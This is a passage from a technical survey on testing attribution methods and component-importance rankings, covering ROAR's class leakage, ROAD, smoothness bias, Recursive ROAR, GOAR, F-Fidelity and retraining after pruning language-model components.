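A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution map marks the object, so ROAR removes pixels on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can then tell the class from where the pixels are missing. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call this class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

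The masks can reveal a picture's class even without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a network trained only on the masks reached almost 80% accuracy for some attribution methods, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

They also separate the two sources of information mathematically. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the damaged image. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one variable reveals about another. Then

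$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is the information the remaining pixel values provide once the mask is known. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The last is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the damaged image. If the removed pixels all have one flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is zero and all the information the mask provides counts toward accuracy.

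A random mask contains no information about the class, so leakage probably explains part of why basic methods do worse than random order. Leakage could also raise accuracy in Keep And Retrain, where higher accuracy improves a method's score.

### ROAD: hiding the mask and skipping the retraining

Rong and colleagues' remedy, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), fills in the removed pixels so that the mask is hard to detect. They set each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal neighbour. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their averages depend on one another, so ROAD solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise to keep a network from recognising exact averages.

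They compared eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the rankings of these methods agreed:

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The figures are rank correlations. When removed pixels are filled with a flat colour, the MoRF and LeRF rankings show no agreement. For instance, SmoothGrad applied to IG ranked first of four IG variants under LeRF and last under MoRF. It ranked first under both when the pixels were filled with neighbour averages.

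Because retraining now changes the ranking so little, Rong and colleagues leave it out, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Skipping retraining also removes the main conceptual problem with ROAR, because the test then uses the network that the attribution method was supposed to explain.

Agreement between two tests doesn't show that either is right, and Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found that agreement doesn't carry over well to other settings. They first ran ordinary deletion tests with eight attribution methods, six image networks and four datasets. The rankings agreed strongly (a rank correlation above 0.8) in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between datasets. MoRF and LeRF rankings never agreed strongly. The rankings were stable only across stages of the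 same training run.

They then tried ROAD on two combinations of network and dataset, ResNet-18 on satellite images and Inception-v4 on Food 101, in both removal orders. None of the correlations was strong. The 0.58 and 0.61 that Rong and colleagues reported would also have missed the 0.8 threshold, so the two sets of results conflict less than they may seem to. An attribution method may also work better on one network than on another, in which case a correct test should give different rankings. Either way, a ranking from one network and one dataset is a poor basis for choosing a method for others.

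### The advantage of smooth maps

Spreading the same number of missing pixels differently can change a ROAR score enormously. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels from CUB-200, a set of pictures of 200 bird species. One removes scattered random pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. Accuracy after retraining was:

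| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither pattern depends on the network, yet at 90% their scores differ by 57 percentage points. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered gaps leave most of the picture recognisable, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

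This casts doubt on the best results in the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two successful methods, tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels that are more spread out. But they compared every method with removing scattered random pixels. Removing a random rectangle would have been a much harder baseline for the two successful methods. Without it, we can't tell how much of their lead came from finding the right pixels and how much came from removing pixels in clumps.

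Song and colleagues also give a minimal example in which a useless map gets the better score. An input consists of two coin flips, and the label is the result of the first. Some models rely on the first coin and others on the second, and the attribution map correctly gives 2 to the coin the model relies on and 1 to the other. ROAR removes the higher-scoring coin, so if the model relies on the second coin, the first one stays and a new model can predict the label perfectly from it.

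A new map replaces both scores with their sum, which is always 3, and subtracts a tiny amount from the second. This map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. But it always ranks the first coin highest, so ROAR removes that coin, and a new model trained without it can only guess. The useless map therefore gets a better ROAR score than the correct one. The example proves only that this is possible, because the tie-break happens to favour the coin that determines the label. If it had favoured the other coin, the useless map would have got the worst possible score.

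The experiments on real images show that it happens often. Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps with two simple filters. A Gaussian filter blurs the map, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score nearby. Neither uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about how the network works. There were 81 comparisons in all, from three datasets, nine maps and three shares removed:

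| Test | Better after max-pooling | Better after Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Some of the differences were small, and the 81 comparisons overlap a good deal, but the direction is consistent. Across unfiltered maps, a measure of mask roughness accounts for 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. ROAD's bias is unsurprising, since a single missing pixel is easy to reconstruct from its neighbours but a large hole has to be filled from its edges.

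Blurring may also make a map a better estimate of importance, because averaging neighboring values reduces noise. The filter experiment can't separate this benefit from a bias in the test. The comparison of scattered pixels with rectangles is clearer evidence of bias, because neither pattern contains any real information about importance. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting the roughness of the maps next to the scores. Their experiments cover only images, so the bias may look different in text.

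### Recursive ROAR: ranking again after each removal

ROAR ranks the features only once, so it can miss redundant ones. Suppose a film review contains the words "great" and "liked", and either is enough to show that it is positive. If the model uses only "great", a faithful ranking puts only that word at the top, but a new model trained without it can use "liked" instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recompute the scores after each round. They mask 10% of the words, train a new model, score the remaining words with it, and mask the next 10%. "Liked" should then rise to the top of the new ranking. Rescoring the remaining components during a sweep uses the same idea.

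On the 16-feature dataset, with the weights of a linear model as importance scores, Recursive ROAR gave exactly the curve of the ideal order, and ordinary ROAR did worse. On medical records of diabetes patients, which contain many redundancies, only the recursive version showed that ranking features by gradient was better than ranking them at random.

To compare methods, they divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the largest area possible:

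$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

Here $r$ is the share of words masked, $p$ is performance under the method's ranking and $b$ is performance under random order. A score of 0 means the ranking is no better than random, and 100% means performance falls immediately to its level with every word masked.

No method was best on all eight datasets. On SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, IG scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a transformer, and −13.9% with an older recurrent network. On one synthetic reasoning task, IG scored −27.9% with RoBERTa while the plain gradient scored 34.0%, even though IG took about 50 times as much computation.

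Recursive ROAR still leaks the label. If "bad" scores highly in negative reviews, the test masks it there, and any "bad" left visible suggests a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can only make a method look less faithful than it is. But comparisons between methods may be unfair, because some methods leak more than others. Each round also moves the test further from the original model, since most of the rankings come from retrained replacements. Madsen and colleagues accept that the test evaluates a method for a type of model and task, not for one particular trained model.

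### GOAR: moving the whole image

All of these tests either remove a pixel completely or leave it unchanged. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, show why that can hide differences between methods. In one of their artificial datasets, each example has 64 numbers, all near +1 in one class and all near −1 in the other. Any single number is almost enough to identify the class, so accuracy stays high until nearly all the numbers are removed, whatever the order. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result for the correct attribution vector and for versions of it with a lot of noise mixed in.

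GOAR shifts the whole image in the direction opposite to the attribution map by subtracting a multiple of the map. This alone would leave traces of the map in the image, and a retrained network could learn the class from them. GOAR therefore adds a little noise to the shifted image and cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into natural-looking ones. It then retrains the classifier and counts the examples that the classifier has misclassified at any point as the shifts grow.

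Park and colleagues tested GOAR on simple models whose true feature weights are known. On a dataset of personal incomes, GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each method found the most important features, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.75. GOAR had the highest correlation in 17 of 18 comparisons. These tests probably suit GOAR, because in a simple linear model the feature weights are also the direction that separates the classes. GOAR makes less sense for methods whose scores are squared or otherwise have no direction. Park and colleagues agree that removing single pixels is acceptable when the aim is only to rank them. GOAR also needs a diffusion model for each kind of data, and cleaning the CIFAR-10 images takes three to four minutes each time.

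### F-Fidelity: training on random masks

A network can be trained to handle missing inputs without using attribution maps. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes the original network once on inputs with random parts removed, then uses the resulting network to test every attribution method. Because the masks are random, the network can't learn to predict the label from them.

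The test itself also has to stay within what the network has practised. If random masks removed at most a share $\beta$ of the $n$ features, and the attribution method marks $s$ features as important, F-Fidelity removes

$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

features, drawn at random from the $s$ marked ones, where $\alpha$ is a share the experimenter chooses. With 1,000 pixels, 400 of them marked, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it removes 100 of the 400 and records the average loss of accuracy. A matching test removes unmarked pixels, as in LeRF.

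Zheng and colleagues needed cases with a known answer, so they took a good attribution map and replaced more and more of it with noise. A sound test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well each test ranked them when removing important pixels, where 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse (the paper prints the opposite signs). "Random part" is R-Fidelity, an earlier method that removes a random part of the marked pixels but doesn't train the network further.

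| Dataset and original map | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | Random part | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is at least as good as the others in every row, but most of the improvement seems to come from removing only a random part of the marked pixels. The extra training changes the result in only one of the four rows. On a dataset of short film reviews, F-Fidelity could not improve on ordinary deletion, which already put the versions in the right order.

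ROAR's −0.99 means that noisier maps got better scores. A preference for smooth masks can't explain this result, because Grad-CAM produces smooth, coarse maps and noise breaks them up. Leakage might explain it, since a smooth patch over the object reveals the object's rough location and shape to the new network. The two biases can apparently shift scores in opposite directions, and it is hard to predict which will be stronger on a new dataset.

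The noise test is also fairly easy. Passing it shows that Zheng and colleagues' method can detect random damage to one map, but not that it can choose correctly between two attribution methods. The further-trained network is still not quite the one that produced the maps.

One way to close that gap is to train the model on random masks. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does this while fine-tuning RoBERTa, so that masked words are a normal input and the deletion test can run on the model itself. Performance didn't fall on any of the 16 datasets tested. However, because the masking has to be part of training, the method can't check explanations of a finished model without changing that model.

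## Retraining after removing components

A ROAR-style test doesn't work for a network's internal parts. It would delete the top-ranked neurons, train a new network without them from random weights, and measure how much accuracy it loses. But a neuron's role is specific to the network it was trained in, so the neurons left out of the new network don't correspond to the ones that were ranked.

### Why a literal copy of ROAR fails

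The top-left pixel is in the same place for every network that looks at the picture. Hidden units have no such fixed position. Take the gated MLP described earlier, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. If someone reorders the gate and up rows and then reorders the columns of the down projection to match, the output stays the same:

$$W^{\text{down}}P^{\top}\big[\text{act}(PW^{\text{gate}}x)\odot(PW^{\text{up}}x)\big] = W^{\text{down}}\big[\text{act}(W^{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W^{\text{up}}x)\big]$$

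Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An MLP with three hidden units has six equivalent orderings, and one with 14,336 units, as in Llama-3.1-8B, has 14,336 factorial. After a new training run, neuron 9,204 might compute what neuron 17 computed before, or several neurons might each compute part of it.

The test also wouldn't show whether a ranking is good. Before training, the weights of every unit in a layer come from the same random distribution, so deleting any 30% of the units just leaves a narrower layer. Two rankings that remove the same number of units from each layer would get the same score on average, even if one were the reverse of the other. If each ranking covered all layers together, the test would mostly compare how many units each one removes from each layer.

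The retraining therefore has to start from weights that the original model shares, such as the damaged model's own weights or an earlier pretrained state. Neuron 17 then has a definite starting point, though retraining may still change its function. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT five times per task, with different random starting weights in the task-specific output layer, and pruned each version. Agreement on which attention heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A ranking from one training run is therefore a poor guide to the next. The heads didn't necessarily change function, though, since most had low importance scores and were about equally safe to prune.

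### What each kind of retraining measures

The simplest workable design is to fine-tune the damaged model and measure it again. This tests whether the remaining parts can learn to do what the removed parts did. Suppose one head copies a name to the output, and a second head could learn to do the same in a few hundred training steps. Removing the first head breaks the original model, so a faithful ranking puts it near the top. After fine-tuning, the damage is gone and the ranking looks no better than a random one. Low damage after fine-tuning shows that a component is replaceable, but the original model may still have relied on it heavily.

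Hooker and colleagues saw a related problem with inputs, which is that a retrained model can start using features the original model ignored. They advise masking any features the original is known to ignore before retraining. The equivalent for components would be to remove every unused backup first, which is impractical when some backups can't be detected in the intact model.

During fine-tuning, the experimenter has to hold the removed components at zero, because ordinary training can make them nonzero again. If only the gate row of a unit is zero, for example, that row usually still receives a gradient through the intact up row and becomes nonzero at the first step. If both rows are zero, neither receives a gradient and the unit stays off. The intact model should also get the same amount of extra training, or the experimenter will mistake the general benefit of more training for recovery.

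A second design trains the model with random components switched off before the test, much as F-Fidelity trains on randomly masked inputs. The experimenter switches off a different set at each training step. After training, they recompute the attribution scores and run the ordinary sweep. Because the model has been trained with components missing, less of the damage should come from distribution shift. But this training also encourages backups, so the model may stop relying on single components that were essential before. The scores and sweep results therefore describe the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

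Training with random masks also only partly prepares the model for MoRF. A random mask that removes 10% of the components removes, on average, only 10% of the top-ranked ones, whereas MoRF removes the top-ranked ones all at once. The model may never have been trained with that particular combination missing. LeRF has the same problem in principle, though it matters less if the model still works.

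The third design keeps retraining to a minimum. The experimenter refits either the constants that replace the removed components, as in optimal ablation, or both those constants and the gains in the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP. Llama-3.1-8B has 266,240 of these gains among its 8 billion parameters. The gains can correct a signal that has become too strong or too weak, but they have much less capacity than the full set of weights to learn a missing function.

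These adjustments can form a series in which each stage includes the previous one. Let $\ell_{\text{zero}}$ be the loss after zeroing, $\ell_{\text{const}}$ the loss with the best constants, $\ell_{\text{norm}}$ the loss with the best constants and gains, and $\ell_{\text{full}}$ the loss when all the remaining weights can change too. If each stage finds the best settings for the text it trains on, then

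$$\ell_{\text{zero}} \ge \ell_{\text{const}} \ge \ell_{\text{norm}} \ge \ell_{\text{full}}$$

because every stage could leave its additional parameters unchanged. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 2.4 and the four values are 6.4, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.5. Of the 4.0 points of damage, constants repair 3.0, so most of the damage came from the zeros being abnormal values. Gains repair another 0.2, and retraining the weights repairs 0.7, which probably reflects relearning. The last 0.1 is what the rest of the model couldn't replace. Fine-tuning alone would have shown only that 3.9 points were recoverable, without separating the abnormal values from the relearning.

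Between refitting constants and fine-tuning the whole model, there is local reconstruction. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, repair a pruned language model one part at a time, usually one transformer block. They adjust the block's remaining weights so that its output matches the activations of the original model:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\ \big\lVert f(X;\theta) - f(X;\, M_\theta \odot \hat\theta)\big\rVert_2^2$$

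Here $f$ is the block, $X$ its input, $\theta$ its original weights, $\hat\theta$ the adjusted ones, and $M_\theta$ a mask that keeps the pruned weights at zero. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B after half its weights were pruned with Wanda. MaskLoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of additional parameters throughout it, while keeping the pruned weights at zero.

| Repair | Perplexity | Average task accuracy | Compute time |
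|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.14 | 56.6% | 3 minutes |
| Local reconstruction | 7.68 | 58.2% | 1.4 hours |
| MaskLoRA | 7.70 | 58.1% | 19 hours |

Local reconstruction works as well as MaskLoRA here and uses 64 times fewer text samples. It is also better for testing, because each block has to reproduce the original activations and so has less freedom to find a new way of doing the task. But some relearning is still possible. Wagner and colleagues found that repairing whole blocks usually works better than repairing each weight matrix separately, which they say is because the matrices in a block can compensate for one another's errors.

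### Recovery training can hide a poor ranking

Eswar and colleagues point out that a pruning method with an unfaithful ranking can still reach its perplexity target after recovery training. This is good for someone who only wants a smaller model, but it makes the final perplexity weak evidence that the ranking is faithful.

Prasanna and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to a component-level ROAR. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language-understanding tasks, scored the heads with the gradient measure $I_h$ from Michel and colleagues, and extended the measure to whole MLPs. They removed the lowest-scoring parts step by step for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. The remaining parts formed the high-ranked subnetwork. For comparison, they built a random subnetwork of the same size and a low-ranked one, made of the removed parts plus enough randomly chosen remaining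 parts to match the size. They then reset each subnetwork to BERT's pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. They also repeated the experiment with individual weights, ranked by magnitude.

The scores below are averages over seven of the tasks, recalculated from the published results and multiplied by 100. The full model scores 80.

| Parts kept | Heads and MLPs, before → after retraining | Single weights, before → after retraining |
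|---|---|---|
| High-ranked | 73 → 74 | 74 → 79 |
| Random | 57 → 71 | 34 → 58 |
| Low-ranked | 49 → 67 | 32 → 47 |

Retraining narrows the gap between high-ranked and low-ranked components from 24 points to 6 for heads and MLPs, but only from 42 to 32 for single weights. The kind of component therefore seems to matter a great deal, although overlap between the high-ranked and low-ranked subnetworks could explain part of the difference. If the high-ranked subnetwork contains 60% of the heads, a low-ranked one of the same size must share a third of its heads with it. The weight-pruned subnetworks were mostly smaller, so they didn't have to overlap as much.

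The low-ranked heads and MLPs may also recover because the tasks are easy. These subnetworks average 67 across all nine tasks after retraining, about the same as a much simpler recurrent network with ready-made word vectors (66). Pretraining still helps, since a randomly initialised BERT of the same size reaches only 52. The remaining gap didn't close when Prasanna and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning of the low-ranked subnetworks from three epochs to six, and the average fell slightly.

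Retraining can also make differences between rankings easier to see. In another experiment, the researchers kept only the heads and MLPs that had survived in all five runs, 10 to 30% of the model, and compared them with an equally small set of the parts least likely to survive. Before retraining, both sets had nearly stopped working. The high-ranked set averaged 41 over the same seven tasks and the low-ranked set 33. After retraining, the averages were 70 and 52. The two sets ended within a point of each other on two of the tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging the sentiment of film reviews. On a sentence-similarity task, the high-ranked set reached 80 and the low-ranked set only 13. Retraining therefore narrows the gap between rankings when only one leaves a working model, but it can widen the gap when neither does.

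An earlier study of image networks also found that different rankings ended up almost equal. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) removed filters, the small pattern detectors that a convolutional network slides across an image, from the VGG-16 network. They compared random removal with six rankings. They fine-tuned the network for one epoch after pruning each layer, then for 12 more at the end on a tenth of the training data. With half the filters removed, accuracy ranged from 54.3% for a gradient-based ranking to 59.3% for filter size ($\ell_1$ norm), with random removal at 56.9%. When they fine-tuned on all the training data, the spread shrank from 5.0 points to 1.3, and random removal reached 67.0%, close to the intact network's 69%. On ResNet-50, which has more layers, random removal did slightly better than filter size in all six comparisons.

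Mittal and colleagues conclude that pruned networks recover because they are adaptable, whichever ranking is used. The networks clearly adapt, but the experiment is weaker evidence on whether retraining hides the advantage of a good ranking, because the rankings may not have been very good. Before retraining, random removal did no more damage than the other rankings, except in the first four layers, where removing the smallest filters did less. Mittal and colleagues also removed the same share of filters from every layer, so the experiment didn't test how well each ranking chose between layers.

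Wagner and colleagues report the same convergence in language models of up to 72 billion parameters. After local reconstruction, the gaps between simple and sophisticated pruning rules shrink as the models get larger, and magnitude becomes competitive. They suggest that sophisticated rules had done better partly because they compensated for the lack of reconstruction. In one heading, they call the choice of weights "negligible", which is a stronger claim than their finding that the gaps shrink with size. They removed individual weights at the same rate in every layer. In the row audit, most of the attribution methods' advantage over random order came from choosing the right layers, so their result may not apply to rows ranked in a single list across all layers.

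Recovery also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits curves to the damage at different pruning levels, with an exponent that describes how steeply performance falls. Fine-tuning on WikiText-2 lowered this exponent from about 0.73 to 0.47 for language modelling, but helped less with question answering. This could mean that knowledge is harder to restore than fluency, though training on encyclopedia text is also closer to language modelling than to question answering.

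Curves measured after retraining may not be smooth either. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for code did better after fine-tuning with 10% or 15% pruned than with 5%. The extra pruning itself probably didn't help, and variation between training runs is one possible explanation. A sweep with fine-tuning therefore needs several runs at each pruning level, as in ROAR.

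The importance of the surviving components may also change. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) compares the importance ranks of surviving heads and MLP channels before and after pruning, with 10 to 50% removed. The same check could help determine when to rescore the remaining components in a sweep with fine-tuning. Rescoring them would make the sweep a component version of Recursive ROAR.

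### Relearning a removed concept

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied what happens inside the model during recovery. They trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, zeroed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives F1, a score that combines missed names and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

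| Stage | DistilBERT, top half removed | DistilGPT2, top half removed | DistilGPT2, random half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability and regained nearly all of it within two epochs of retraining. The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did more than four times as much damage as removing the top-ranked ones, so the top-ranked neurons were not the ones that mattered most for the task. The fast recovery in the middle column may be partly due to how little performance was lost. The original models were trained on the task for only three epochs, so further training probably also explains some of the improvement beyond the starting score.

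Lo and colleagues found that the concept moved toward earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the share of surviving neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% to 9% in the last layer and rose from 14% to 20% two layers earlier. Some of this shift is automatic, because they had removed the last layer's most responsive neurons. They also found that the neurons that came to represent the concept had tended to respond to similar words before. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" too. The relationship was loose, and they caution against drawing a definite link.

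A harmful ability removed by deleting components can come back with later training. But the retraining data here contained many labelled place names, so it directly trained the ability the models had lost. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might restore much less.

### What the tests cost

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods at five levels of removal, with five runs each, so the ROAR half of their experiment required $18 \times 5 \times 5 = 450$ training runs per dataset. That was feasible for a standard image network, but the same experiment on a language model would require 450 pretraining runs.

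The row audit by Eswar and colleagues took three to nine hours per model on one graphics processor, including the tests of task accuracy. Repairing all 252 of the audit's damaged models at the speeds in Wagner and colleagues' table would take about 350 hours with local reconstruction and 4,800 hours with MaskLoRA. These are rough estimates because the two studies used different processors and removed different components. Testing three levels of removal instead of 18 would cut the number of damaged models to 42 and the local reconstruction time to about 59 hours, not counting repeated runs.

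Training on random masks would take far less time than repairing every damaged model, since the whole sweep can use one fine-tuned model. If the mask training took as long as a MaskLoRA run, the total would be about a day.

| | One-shot sweep | Fine-tuned sweep | Mask-trained model | ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the model work without these components? | Can the rest learn to replace them? | Does a model used to missing components work without these? | Can a new model learn the task without these inputs? |
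| Model tested | The original, damaged | A repaired version of the original | A fine-tuned version of the original | A new model for each run |
| Exposure to distribution shift | High, especially in MoRF | Low after enough training | Lower, but top-ranked sets remain unusual | Low, though masks can leak the label |
| Effect of redundancy | Existing backups hide damage | Existing and newly learned backups hide damage | Training may create backups | Other inputs with the same information hide the loss |
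| Cost | 3 to 9 hours for seven rankings | One repair per damaged model | One fine-tuning run, then a sweep | 450 trainings per dataset for 18 methods |

For interpretability, the one-shot sweep is the best starting point because it tests the model that the scores describe. Refitting the replacement constants is a sensible second step if the MoRF damage might come from abnormal values. Full fine-tuning tests a changed model and can make a correct ranking look worthless.

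For pruning, the test should match what the engineer plans to do. If the pruned model will be used without retraining, as in the experiments of Hatefi and colleagues, a one-shot LeRF sweep is the right test. If recovery training will follow, the model pruned with each ranking should receive that training before the rankings are compared. The comparison should include a random ranking, which may do just as well without computing any attributions.

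Model edits need testing both before and after further training. One-shot removal with layer-matched controls can show that the chosen components produce the change. The edited model should then undergo the kind of fine-tuning its users are likely to do, with repeated checks to see whether the old behaviour returns.
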